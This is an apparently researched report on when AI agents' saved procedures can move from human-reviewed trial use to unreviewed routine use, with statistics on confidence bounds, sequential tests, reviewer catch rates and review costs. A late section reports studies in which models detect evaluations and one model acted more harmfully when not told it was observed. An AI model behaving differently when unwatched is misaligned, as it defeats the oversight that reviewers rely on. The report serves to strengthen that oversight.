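# Promoting AI agent procedures from trial to routine use on the strength of their execution records

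## What an agent procedure is and what a promotion policy decides

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools. For example, it searches a database, fills in a form or sends a message, then reads the result and picks the next step. By default it keeps nothing from one task to the next. The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of error a hundred times and still works out the next fix from scratch. Developers therefore increasingly let agents save a method that worked and reload it for similar tasks. Most papers call the saved method a skill and some call it a workflow, but this report uses the plainer word "procedure".

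A promotion policy is the set of rules an organisation uses to decide whether an agent procedure may start running without anyone checking the result. One successful run is not enough to settle this.

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that it charged her twice. The shop's support agent has no procedure for this, so it works out the steps as it goes. It looks up her account, finds two orders for the same coffee grinder placed forty seconds apart, checks that neither has left the warehouse, cancels the second, refunds the charge and writes back to her. A supervisor reviews and approves the result. The agent then uses its log to write the steps down as a procedure. The shop gets 400 such requests a month.

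### What the file contains

A procedure is often stored as a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, describes three layers. The first is a name and short description, which the agent uses to judge whether the procedure is relevant. The second is the instructions, which the agent loads once it has chosen the procedure. The third is any scripts, data formats or smaller procedures that the instructions call on. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) gives a short example for scheduling meetings. Its instructions group the available tools by role and separate tools that draft an unsent message from tools that change something outside the agent. This distinction matters a good deal for promotion because someone can rewrite a bad draft before it is sent, whereas an action such as cancelling an order has already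 taken effect by the time anyone reviews it.

Jiang and colleagues describe a procedure as four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, a yes-or-no test of the agent's current observations and goal. π is the policy, the steps themselves, written as text, code or a mixture. T is the termination condition, which determines when the procedure has finished, successfully or not. R is the interface, which consists of the name, inputs and return values that an agent or another procedure uses to call it. The first three come from the options framework, which Sutton and co-workers set out in 1999 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In the refund case, C holds when a customer reports a double charge and the account shows two matching orders. T holds when the payment system confirms the refund or the agent finds no matching pair.

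*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses six parts, and two of its additions help anyone checking the work: the preconditions that must hold before the procedure starts, and the effects it should have. For the refund, the precondition is that neither order has shipped, and the intended effect is that exactly one order stands and the customer has paid once. A checker can compare that effect with the shop's database. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) also includes fallbacks and known pitfalls among the things a procedure encodes, which a file written after one smooth run will lack.

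Much of a procedure's content is ordinary prose that a model interprets anew on every run. In *Skill-Pro* (2026), both the start and stop conditions are written in natural language, and one broad start condition covers the beginning of any task for which the agent has no prior information or feedback. Badhe and colleagues conclude that none of the formats in use verifies the instructions or the start condition before the procedure runs. Code is easier to test in advance, but the decision to use it on a given customer usually still depends on a condition written in natural language.

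### Voyager: one success and in

The best-known early system of this kind is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays Minecraft by having the language model GPT-4 write short programs. GPT-4 is prompted to propose a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and then writes a program for it. The agent runs the program in the game and adds the game's messages and any error reports to the prompt for the next attempt. After each attempt, a second instance of GPT-4 judges from the player's state whether the task is done. If it is, the agent stores the program in a library, indexed by its description so that the agent can find it again. After four rounds without success, the agent moves on to another task.

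When Wang and colleagues removed the check, the number of distinct items the agent discovered fell by 73%. The library also helped the agent with unfamiliar tasks. Starting in a new world with an empty inventory, the agent averaged 18 to 21 rounds on each of four such tasks with the library and 26 to 36 without it. Without the library, it also failed to make a diamond pickaxe in one of three attempts.

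Voyager promotes a program after one success, as judged by another copy of the model that wrote it, with no trial period or human involvement. Li groups Voyager with the systems that only add to or refine their libraries, so it doesn't remove programs either. This is reasonable in Minecraft, where a bad program wastes some game time, but Wang and colleagues note that physical robots would need safety constraints set by humans. They also report that the checking model sometimes errs, for instance by failing to recognise spider string as a sign that the player had beaten a spider. That mistake discards a good program, but in a shop it would be more expensive to make the opposite mistake and admit a bad one.

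### Why one success is weak evidence

Suppose the refund procedure goes wrong in 2 of every 100 cases, and a much worse version goes wrong in 30 of every 100. The first has a 98% chance of succeeding on its first run, but the second still has a 70% chance, so a single success does little to show which one the shop has. The shop wants to know the failure rate, which is the long-run share of runs that go wrong. It can only estimate that rate from the execution record, the log of the procedure's runs with each outcome and who or what verified it.

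The run a procedure is written from is also an unrepresentative sample. Badhe and colleagues describe systems that write procedures from as few as one to five examples. They warn that unless these procedures are checked by running them, they often overfit to quirks of the original run, contain invented parameter values and have vague conditions for use. The coffee-grinder case might produce the instruction to cancel the second order, which suits an accidental double click but not a customer who ordered again because the first order had her old address. Several systems, including Voyager, also discard failed attempts when they write a procedure, so according to Badhe and colleagues the procedure doesn't account for the ways the task can fail.

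What counts as success depends on the verifier, the person or system that decides whether a run succeeded. Li's survey describes the limits of each type of verifier. A test that executes the procedure is precise but narrow, and passing it does not show that the procedure will work in other cases. A language model acting as judge can assess a wider range of things, but its standards can drift, and a procedure can satisfy its scoring rules without being any good. For the refund, the payment system can confirm that the money went back, but not whether the customer wanted the order cancelled.

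Changing circumstances can also make a procedure unsuitable. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents whose behaviour depends on stored state, describes a standing risk that an agent will distil a procedure from one successful run and later replay it in a situation it no longer fits. Li similarly observes that when tools, models or software versions change, a procedure can remain well formed but work incorrectly.

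Benchmark results support this, although they are averages and individual procedures may differ. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a test suite from February 2026, on which human-curated procedures raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while procedures the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3. Self-written procedures can do well with a competent filter. Li reports that CoEvoSkills, a system of this kind, passed 71.1% of SkillsBench tasks with its verifier and 41.1% without it.

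A promotion policy needs to filter even frequently used procedures, because they may not improve results. In SkillFlow-Bench, another benchmark that Li covers, agents running on Kimi K2.5 used their saved procedures at a rate of 66.87% but gained only 0.6 points from them, while those running on GPT 5.3 Codex lost about 6 points. A policy that counts runs instead of verified outcomes would have promoted some of those procedures anyway.

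### Three states and four decisions

Research on what happens to procedures after their creation is very recent. Of the 124 papers Li surveys, 2 date from 2023 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. The 2026 surveys divide the life cycle into seven stages (Jiang and colleagues), eight (Li) or nine (Badhe and colleagues). All three include maintenance and repair after a procedure is saved, and the first and last also explicitly include retirement.

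Most of these authors write mainly about admission, the decision to let a candidate into the library. Admission differs from promotion because an agent can use an admitted procedure every day while a person still approves each result. In a system like Voyager the two happen together, because no one approves the results. Li finds that the more capable systems have moved towards admission in stages, in which a candidate may be tentative, quarantined, promoted, demoted or rolled back. Li also describes one scheme in which a procedure enters on trial and moves up after a set amount of use.

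Three states are enough to decide who checks what. In trial use, a procedure may run only under review or under a limit on unreviewed runs, meaning runs whose result takes effect before any person has checked it. In routine use, it runs without a person checking each run. The agent may no longer use a retired procedure, though its history usually stays on file. Promotion moves a procedure from trial to routine use, and demotion moves it back. A promotion policy must specify four things.

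| Decision | What it settles | For the duplicate-order refund |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion rule | What execution record a procedure needs before it may run unreviewed | How many approved refunds, over what variety of orders, and whose approval counts |
| Cap | The largest number of unreviewed runs before a person must look again | How many refunds may go out between two checks by the supervisor |
| Fallback | What happens when the procedure fails or does not apply | The agent tries another method, or passes the customer to a human colleague |
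| Retirement rule | What evidence sends a procedure back to trial or removes it | A wrong cancellation, a run of complaints, a change of payment provider |

These four depend on each other. An organisation with a low cap can use a looser promotion rule, since a mistaken promotion does limited harm before someone notices. A good fallback also limits the harm, provided the agent recognises that it needs one. All four depend on the execution record. Li argues that a system has to record why it admitted each procedure (the run, the test, the approval), because otherwise nobody can later say what a demotion should undo. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory in language models, frame the same requirement as a design question for anything an agent stores: who decides what goes in, and at what confidence threshold?

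Retiring procedures stops harm and also limits the size of the library, which matters because agents get worse at picking the right procedure as the library grows. In the one controlled experiment on library size that Li cites, agents chose correctly 92% of the time with 64 procedures, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Even a procedure that never fails can do damage by making a better one harder to pick. Little has been published on retirement, however. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works, which they call a scoped map and not a census, and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving what an agent knows than on governing, repairing or discarding it.

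### Reading the procedure and checking its runs

"Human review" can mean reviewing the procedure or reviewing its runs. Reviewing the procedure means reading the file once, before it goes into use. Badhe and colleagues mention AgentClick, a system in which engineers approve or change procedures at this point. Reviewing the runs means looking at what the procedure did to each customer's order.

Reading the file takes the same effort however often the procedure is used. An experienced support worker who reads the refund procedure may well notice that it never checks the delivery address, or that it has permission to refund any amount. But she cannot see how the model will interpret "matching orders" when one of them includes a gift voucher, because such failures arise only when the rule is applied to a particular case. Checking runs catches these failures and, unlike reading, produces a record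 of verified outcomes on which to base a promotion, but the work grows with every request. If the agent edits the file, the earlier reading no longer covers it, and the earlier runs are evidence about the old version. If the payment system changes and the file does not, the file will still look sound to a reader even if the procedure no longer works.

Promotion removes only the second job. So having staff read every procedure in the library is worthwhile, but the organisation will still not know how often any of them fails.

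### Too early, too late, never

Suppose the shop promotes the refund procedure right after the coffee grinder case, and 8 of its 400 runs a month go wrong, which is the 2% failure rate assumed above. Some of those customers had ordered two of the same item on purpose and were writing about a different charge. Nobody at the shop notices the mistake until a parcel fails to arrive, and by then the item may be out of stock. The payment system confirmed all 400 refunds, so the execution record looks excellent, and anyone who uses it to decide whether to give the procedure more freedom will conclude that they should.

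Now suppose the shop waits and has the supervisor review every refund for a year, 4,800 in all. If the failure rate stays at 2%, she catches up to 96 errors, which may be worth the effort. But suppose she notices the pattern in the first month and fixes the problem by having the agent ask the customer a question before it cancels anything. She then finds almost nothing in the 4,400 reviews over the other eleven months, and each customer waits for a refund until she reaches the request.

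If the shop never promotes the procedure, someone has to keep reviewing every cancellation, and the work grows with the number of orders. At 400 cancellations a month, approving refunds becomes someone's job. The agent still saves the labour of carrying out each cancellation, and permanent review may be right for a task that comes up five times a year or an action that no one can reverse.

A shop can also promote a procedure at the right time and then never review it again. Six months later the shop changes its payment provider, and the new one issues refunds as store credit unless the request names the original card. The procedure's file hasn't changed, and its record contains 2,400 unreviewed refunds without a complaint, all from before the switch.

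## What a record of successful runs can prove

Suppose the supervisor has reviewed the refund procedure's first ten runs and approved them all. A procedure that never fails would produce this record, but a poor one could too, by luck. The usual way to find out how high its failure rate could be is to pick a rate, calculate the probability of ten straight successes at that rate, and rule the rate out if that probability is very low.

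### The zero-failure bound

If we assume for now that each run fails with probability e, regardless of what happened in the others, then one run succeeds with probability 1 − e and N runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − e)^N. A procedure that fails half the time would complete ten runs without a failure about once in 1,000 attempts, so the shop can dismiss that possibility after ten successes. A procedure that fails 10% of the time would complete ten runs without a failure 35% of the time, which is far too often to dismiss.

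Someone has to decide what counts as "hardly ever". Call this probability d. The usual choice is 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence. N clean runs, meaning runs without a failure, then exclude a failure rate of e when

(1 − e)^N ≤ d

Taking logarithms shows that the shop needs N ≥ ln d / ln(1 − e) clean runs. Solving for e gives the lowest failure rate that N clean runs exclude, 1 − d^(1/N). At 95% confidence, this rate is close to 3/N for all but the shortest records, an approximation called the rule of three.

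Taneja and Weber (2026) apply this formula to promotion in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. Their company, Pheo, makes software that holds an agent's actions for human approval and, by default, stops holding a type of action after ten clean approvals. By the formula, that default is low. With N = 10 and d = 5%, the bound is 25.9%, so ten clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 25%. It takes 29 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of 10%, 59 to rule out 5% and 149 to rule out 2%.

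The 25.9% is the highest failure rate that the record still allows, not the chance that the next run will fail. That chance depends on which failure rates seemed plausible before the first run. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely (a uniform prior), the chance that the next run fails after N clean runs is 1/(N + 2). After ten clean runs it is 1 in 12, or 8.3%, which is the better number for predicting the outcome of the eleventh refund. But promotion would leave hundreds of refunds unreviewed, so the shop should base that decision on the 25.9%.

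### Starting again after a failure

Good procedures often fail this test too. A procedure that fails 2% of the time has only about a 13% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure (0.98^100 ≈ 0.133). If the shop tolerates a 5% failure rate and therefore asks for 59 clean runs, the refund procedure, which fails 2% of the time, is well within that limit but has only a 30% chance of passing on the first attempt.

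In Taneja and Weber's scheme, a rejection sets the count back to zero, so the supervisor usually has to review many more than N runs. To find the average number, write p for the success rate, 1 − e, and A(N) for the average number of reviews it takes to reach N clean runs in a row. The procedure must first reach N − 1, which takes A(N − 1) reviews on average, and then run once more. With probability p that run succeeds and the count is complete. Otherwise the procedure starts again and needs another A(N) reviews. So

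A(N) = A(N − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × A(N)

which rearranges to A(N) = (A(N − 1) + 1)/p. Starting from A(0) = 0 and working upwards gives

A(N) = (1 − p^N) / ((1 − p) × p^N)

Taneja and Weber evaluate this formula for the borderline case, a procedure that fails at exactly the tolerated rate. The last column below gives the results of the same formula for a procedure that fails half as often.

| Tolerated failure rate | Clean runs needed in a row | Average approvals, failing at the tolerated rate | Average approvals, failing at half that rate |
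|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 | 69 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 | 138 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 | 347 |

At 400 requests a month, any of these is practical for the shop. With a 2% failure rate, the refund procedure would need 115 reviews on average to reach 59 successes in a row, which would take about nine days. A task that comes up five times a year would need almost twelve years to reach 59, even with no failures. For tasks like this, Taneja and Weber suggest using the arithmetic as a guide to what an organisation cannot responsibly automate. They also rule out promotion for some types of action, such as deleting a code repository, however long the record.

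The reset also makes the rule more lenient than it looks. The 95% confidence applies to a single attempt at 29 or 59 clean runs, but a shop that starts again after every failure allows unlimited attempts. Any procedure that sometimes works will eventually have a long enough lucky streak, so a bad procedure is delayed but never rejected. The figure of 202 approvals means that a procedure that fails 10% of the time is promoted after about two weeks at the shop.

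One remedy is to require a longer streak at each new attempt. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) study when an agent should trust a saved shortcut instead of reasoning through a problem again. They give the j-th test of a shortcut an error allowance of 6d/(π²j²), so that the allowances never total more than d, however many tests there are. For the shop, with a 5% tolerance, this requires 69 clean runs on the first attempt, 96 on the second and 111 on the third, instead of 59 each time. The chance of ever promoting a procedure that fails more than 5% of the time then stays below 5%, but a good procedure that has an early failure takes longer to be promoted.

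### Rules that allow for some failures

Suppose the shop has a record of 20 refunds. The supervisor rejected the eighth, because the customer had wanted both coffee grinders, and approved the other 19. A rule that resets after a rejection counts only the last 12 runs, while other methods use all 20.

The simplest is the smoothed success rate, (passes + 1)/(trials + 2). Here it is 20/22, or 90.9%, compared with a raw rate of 95%. The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that a short record cannot look perfect. One success out of one, for example, gives 67% instead of 100%. The formula comes from the same uniform prior as the 1 in 12 above. But the smoothed rate does not show how much evidence it is based on. A procedure that had passed 199 of 218 runs would have the same rate, even though the shop would know far more about it.

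The Beta posterior keeps that information. It is a probability distribution over the possible success rates, and its two parameters act as counts of successes and failures. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second, so the refund record gives Beta(20, 2). Its average is the smoothed rate, 20/22. It also gives a 28% chance that the failure rate is below 5%, a 64% chance that it is below 10%, and a 95% chance that it is below 20.7%. A shop that wants to be fairly sure the failure rate is below 5% should keep reviewing.

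The prior need not be uniform. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) works through a case in which one agent passes its output to another, using a Beta(1.4, 0.6) prior, which has the same weight as two earlier runs with a 70% success rate. Two successes raise the estimate from 70% to 85%, a failure then lowers it to 68%, and another success raises it to 73%. The choice of prior matters with so few runs. The paper's most optimistic prior, Beta(1.8, 0.2), would raise the estimate for the refund procedure from 90.9% to 94.5%. The shop should choose its prior before the trial starts, perhaps from the records of similar procedures, because otherwise it can pick whichever prior gives the result it wants.

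Even with a sensible prior, an average success rate is a weak basis for promotion. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses posterior success rates to decide whether to patch, split, compress or retire a procedure. By default, it can compress a procedure after three runs if the estimated success rate is at least 72%. With a uniform prior, three clean runs meet that threshold by giving an estimate of 80%. But by the zero-failure bound, those runs rule out only failure rates above 63%. That may be enough evidence to compress a procedure, but it is not enough to end review.

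A third approach is to calculate a lower confidence limit on the success rate and require that limit to reach a target. The familiar margin of error doesn't work for this. For an observed success rate s over n runs, it depends on √(s(1 − s)/n), which is zero if every run succeeded. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that this zero does not establish a true success rate of 100%. The Wilson bound avoids the problem by using the variation one would expect at each possible true rate, not at the observed one. Its lower limit is

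(s + z²/2n − z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence in one direction. With s = 0.95 and n = 20, the limit is 80.4%, so the failure rate could be as high as 19.6%. The exact calculation, which extends the zero-failure bound to records with failures, gives 21.6%. On ten clean runs the Wilson bound gives 21.3% and the exact one 25.9%. The Wilson bound is thus a little lenient on short, nearly perfect records, which are the ones a promotion policy sees most often, and the exact bound is safer there.

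*READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deciding whether company agents are ready for use. The method sets the agent's thresholds on one set of cases, freezes them, and then requires the 95% lower confidence limit on a separate set to reach the target. The second set is needed because a procedure tends to do well on the cases it was adjusted to fit.

### Checking after every run

The confidence limits above assume that the shop decided in advance how many runs to examine. A supervisor who recalculates the limit after every refund, and promotes the procedure as soon as it looks good enough, gives a bad procedure many chances to pass by luck. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he developed in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing, allows a check after every run.

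The shop chooses a failure rate it would accept, say 2%, and one it would reject, say 10%. It then keeps a score. Each success adds ln(0.98/0.90) = 0.085, the logarithm of the probability of success at the 2% failure rate divided by the probability at the 10% rate. Each failure subtracts ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.609, so one failure cancels about 19 successes. If the shop accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, it promotes the procedure when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and rejects it at −2.94.

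The refund record of nineteen successes and one failure gives a score of 0.009, which is close to the starting value of zero. After these 20 reviews, the shop still needs another 35 runs without a failure, or 55 runs in total, before it can promote the procedure. Two failures in the first five runs would have ended the trial.

A reset rule that requires 29 successes in a row would have promoted this procedure sooner, after run 37, because the reset erases the failure along with the successes before it. Wald's test is better at handling bad procedures. The reset rule eventually promotes every procedure that fails 10% of the time, after 202 runs on average. Wald's test rejects about 19 out of 20 of them, which by his approximation takes about 31 runs. But a procedure that fails 2% of the time needs about 52 runs on average under Wald's test, compared with 40 under the reset rule.

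Checking the results after each run also takes fewer runs on average than fixing the number in advance. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies Wald's test to agents, gives the example of an agent that should succeed 90% of the time but may have slipped to 80%. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 109, while Wald's test needs an average of 52 if the agent still succeeds 90% of the time. *AgentAssay* gives an average of 34 if the agent has slipped to 80%, but this looks too low, since Wald's approximation with the same settings gives about 53.

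The result depends on the two rates. Zhou and colleagues show that when the choice is between failure rates of 5% and 25%, a failure should count for about 7 successes, not 19. A procedure whose true rate lies between the two may be either promoted or refused. The shop also has to fix the rates and the stopping points before it starts. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, and Zhou and colleagues both use newer tests that the shop can stop at any time. Imagine someone who starts with £1 and bets before each run that it will succeed, at odds that would be fair if the procedure were just bad enough to refuse. If it is that bad, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, so the shop can check the total at any time and promote the procedure at £20. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that Wald's test is the special case in which the bettor chooses the best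 possible stake. In one case plotted by Zhou and colleagues, a saved shortcut reached the equivalent of £20 after 33 verified answers.

A shop might want a procedure to do about as well as the agent does without it, and estimate the agent's success rate from past cases. Zhou and colleagues calculate how error in that estimate affects a test that should wrongly trust a borderline procedure 5% of the time. The test wrongly trusts it 34% of the time when the baseline is estimated from 20 runs, 25% with 100 runs, and still 8% with 1,000 runs. Their solution is to compare the procedure and the agent on the same requests. In what they call shadow mode, the agent answers each request as usual, while the procedure's answer is recorded but not used.

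### When the runs resemble each other

All these methods treat each run as new evidence, even when the runs are nearly alike. Suppose 59 clean refunds all came from one weekend sale, and most were for the same model of coffee grinder, ordered twice by an accidental double click. The shop would learn a lot about that case and little about refunds involving gift vouchers or changed addresses.

Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, measured the effect in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. The tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates drawn at random between 0 and 100%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 0.025 on the average success rate. The correct figure, allowing for the fact that there were only 20 tasks, was 0.073, nearly three times as large. The 400 attempts were worth about as much as 47 independent ones. The reason is that the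 variance of the average has two parts:

variance = (variation between tasks)/M + (variation between attempts)/(M × N)

where M is the number of tasks and N the number of attempts at each. More attempts shrink the second part but do nothing to the first. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes a related point about runs that influence each other: the average may still be usable, but the uncertainty around it will look too small.

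How much this matters depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. At 0, repeating a task is as informative as trying a new one, and at 1 a repeat adds nothing. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found values from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark of general tasks for agents, depending on the model. A set of n runs with a correlation of ρ is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. At 0.304, repeats of one task are never worth more than 3.3 independent runs, however many there are. If the shop's 59 refunds fell into groups of five similar orders, with the same correlation within each group, they would be worth about 27 independent runs, too few even for a 10% tolerance.

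*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on human ratings of language models, rearranges the formula to find how many correlated observations are equivalent to a given number of independent ones. If the correlation between any two refunds were just 0.01, the shop would need 143 refunds to match 59 independent ones. If it were above 0.017, no number of refunds would be enough.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a single narrow procedure, because benchmarks deliberately mix easy and hard tasks. The formula also describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to the zero-failure bound. But the correction always raises the thresholds, which Taneja and Weber acknowledge are minimums.

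The shop's best response is to require variety as well as numbers, for example clean runs across different products, payment methods and reasons for the duplicate. It can also test for clustering. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) suggests comparing how often several attempts all succeed with how often they would if they were independent. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time, five independent runs should all succeed 59% of the time. If the shop groups its refunds into batches of five from the same day and 80% of the batches are clean, the failures are clustered, and the shop should find out what the bad days have in common before it relies on the total.

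### Many procedures and many runs

When each promotion decision carries a 5% risk of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong promotion grows with the number of decisions. Taneja and Weber calculate that an organisation making 100 separate decisions should expect about 5 wrong promotions and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. These figures are the worst case, because they assume that all 100 procedures fail at the tolerated rate. If only 20 of them are that bad, the expected number of wrong promotions is 1.

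The standard remedy is to divide the 5% risk of a wrong promotion among the 100 decisions, so that each gets 0.05%. For a tolerated failure rate of 5%, each procedure then needs 149 clean runs instead of 59. That is about two and a half times as many runs per procedure for a hundred times as many decisions, which a busy shop could manage. This keeps the risk of any wrong promotion below 5% whether or not the procedures tend to fail together, but it does not stop them failing together. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Their failures overlapped less when the second agent used a different model. A shop that runs all its procedures on one model might therefore have no trouble for months and then several failures at once.

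A low failure rate also produces many failures over enough runs. At 0.5%, 1,000 unreviewed runs produce 5 failures on average, and Taneja and Weber put the chance of at least one at 99.3%. They suggest that an organisation first decide how many failures it can accept over a period, then calculate the rate it needs. If the shop handles 1,200 refunds a quarter and can accept one wrong cancellation in that time, it needs a rate of about 0.08%. Ruling out a higher rate takes 3,594 clean runs, or nine months of reviewing every refund. Few organisations would do that, and a low cap may be cheaper.

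### What the reviewer contributes

Taneja and Weber's most serious objection to their own method is that a person was checking the runs in the record. The record therefore measures the failure rate under review, but the decision to promote depends on the failure rate without review. They know of no way to estimate that second rate from the approval record alone.

When the supervisor rejects a refund because of an error, the rejection counts against the procedure. But if she quietly corrects the error and approves the refund, the record makes the procedure look more reliable than it is. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes agents for scientific computing, rightly requires evidence that an agent can work reliably without human correction before it runs unattended. If the supervisor changes the amount of a refund and then approves it, the shop should therefore record a failure.

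Errors that she misses are harder to account for because they enter the record as successes. If she catches 60% of wrong refunds, she will reject only 3% of runs from a procedure that fails 5% of the time. To exclude a true failure rate of 5%, the shop must therefore exclude a rejection rate of 3%, which takes 99 runs without a rejection instead of 59. A low rejection rate may also mean that she has stopped checking carefully, as *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) points out.

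The shop can, however, measure the supervisor's catch rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewer finds. The shop might slip in a refund for a customer who clearly wanted both items and see whether the supervisor stops it. The estimate will be too high if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. It also requires a reasonable number of planted errors, since finding six out of ten is weak evidence for a catch rate of 60%, for the same reasons that ten clean runs are weak evidence about the procedure. The paper also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that an organisation can tell whether they ever disagree with it.

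A test that scores the agent and its reviewers together can completely hide how well the procedure performs. *READY or Not* evaluated policies that let an agent handle some cases and send the rest to a person. When it assumed that human review succeeds 80% of the time, 318 of 496 policies qualified, but 311 did so by sending every case to review. The results for those 311 policies contained no evidence about how the agent would do alone. The shop should check how many cases the procedure handled itself before looking at the success rate.

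### Whether behaviour changes when review ends

Even a perfect reviewer cannot show how an agent behaves when nobody is reviewing it. If the agent's instructions mention that a supervisor will approve each refund, promotion changes those instructions, which may change the agent's output. Models can also detect signs that someone is testing them. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which language models distinguished evaluations from ordinary use. In the paper's own tests, one of the characters a model was playing remarked that it was being put through a "lightning round" of scenarios. These tests were single runs in one long conversation, so they only illustrate the possibility.

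*HarvestBench* (2026) measured a change in behaviour directly, in a game where agents can run over animals or pay to avoid them. When the instructions stated that this was an evaluation and that someone was recording the agent's actions, the rate at which Anthropic's Sonnet model killed animals fell from 19% to 10%. The smaller Haiku model showed no statistically significant change. The evidence is mixed even for Sonnet, because models that described the task as a game or simulation in their reasoning were no more likely to spare the animals. The game is also very different from handling refunds. Still, the result shows that an organisation cannot assume the two failure rates are equal.

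The best reply is to collect some of the evidence after promotion. During the trial, the shop can remove any mention of approval from the agent's instructions, so that they stay the same afterwards. Once the procedure is promoted, the supervisor can check a random one in twenty refunds after they have gone through, without any signal to the agent. At 400 refunds a month, that is 60 checks in three months. If all 60 are clean, the shop has again excluded a failure rate of 5%, this time for the procedure working alone. The same doubts about similar cases and missed errors apply, and by then the procedure will also have issued 1,140 unchecked refunds.

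## What review costs and how many unreviewed runs to allow

A long record can show the shop that its refund procedure fails less than 5% or 2% of the time. Whether that failure rate is low enough depends on what a review and a mistake each cost.

### When checking a run pays

Suppose a review takes the supervisor ten minutes, which costs the shop $4. She catches 90% of the wrong refunds she looks at, and each one that goes out costs the shop $150 in replacement goods, postage and lost custom. These figures are invented, and a real organisation would put in its own. Write c for the cost of a review, e for the failure rate, q for the share of errors she catches and L for the loss per error. A review saves e × q × L on average, so it pays when

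c < e × q × L

or, rearranged, when e is above c/(qL). For the shop this is $4/(0.9 × $150) = 2.96%, or about 3%. If the procedure fails 2% of the time, each $4 review saves $2.70, and the shop does better to let the refunds go. If it fails 10% of the time, each review saves $13.50.

A review can cost more than the supervisor's time. If waiting for her approval costs the shop another $2 per customer in goodwill, the break-even rate rises from 2.96% to 4.4%. She will also stop some correct refunds, but this matters less. If she stops one correct refund in 100 and each costs $20 to put right, the break-even rate rises only from 2.96% to 3.1%.

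The loss from a mistake also varies between refunds. At a failure rate of 2%, checking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than $222, so the shop could promote the procedure for coffee grinder refunds and still send every espresso machine refund to the supervisor. The shop can use the formula to set this limit in advance, but people tend to discover such limits late. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.

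Under the zero-failure bound, the shop needs 100 clean runs to exclude the break-even failure rate of 2.96%, and reviewing them costs $400. Because the supervisor misses one error in ten, the shop should raise that to 111 runs, or $444. A shop that considered only the next refund would stop after 32 clean runs, when the chance that the next run fails, assuming a uniform prior, drops below the break-even rate. But there would still be a 37% chance that the procedure's true failure rate is above it. The 68 further reviews needed to reach 100 cost $272, less than two wrong refunds, so they are worth paying for.

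### Four policies over a year

The shop handles 4,800 of these refunds a year. An unreviewed refund costs $3 on average if the procedure fails 2% of the time and $15 if it fails 10%. A reviewed refund costs $4.30 on average at the 2% failure rate and $5.50 at the 10% rate, which includes $4 for the review and the cost of errors the supervisor misses. The table shows the total cost under four policies. The last column covers a procedure that works well until the shop changes its payment provider in July.

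| Policy | Fails 2% of the time | Fails 10% of the time | Fails 2% for six months, then 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the procedure once, then check nothing | $14,400 | $72,000 | $43,200 |
| Check every run | $20,600 | $26,400 | $23,500 |
| Check until 100 clean runs in a row, then nothing | $14,800 | $27,200 | $43,600 |
| Check one run in ten for ever | $15,000 | $67,400 | $41,200 |

The first row assumes that the reading costs $40 and changes nothing. Preventing one wrong refund would save almost four times that, but the shop can't tell from the reading which column it is in, and the first two columns differ by nearly $58,000.

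Checking until promotion works well in those two columns. Compared with checking nothing, it costs about $400 more if the procedure is good and saves about $45,000 if it is bad. With the resets, a good procedure needs 286 reviews on average, and one that fails 10% of the time has about a 3% chance of being promoted during the year. But in the last column this policy is the most expensive of the four, because the failure rate rises after promotion, when nobody is reviewing the runs.

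Checking one run in ten looks poor in the table because the supervisor only corrects the errors she finds. With 40 checks a month, she would reject about one refund every six weeks before July and nearly one a week afterwards. If she acted on that increase, the checks would be worth far more than the corrections alone.

### Dodge's sampling plan

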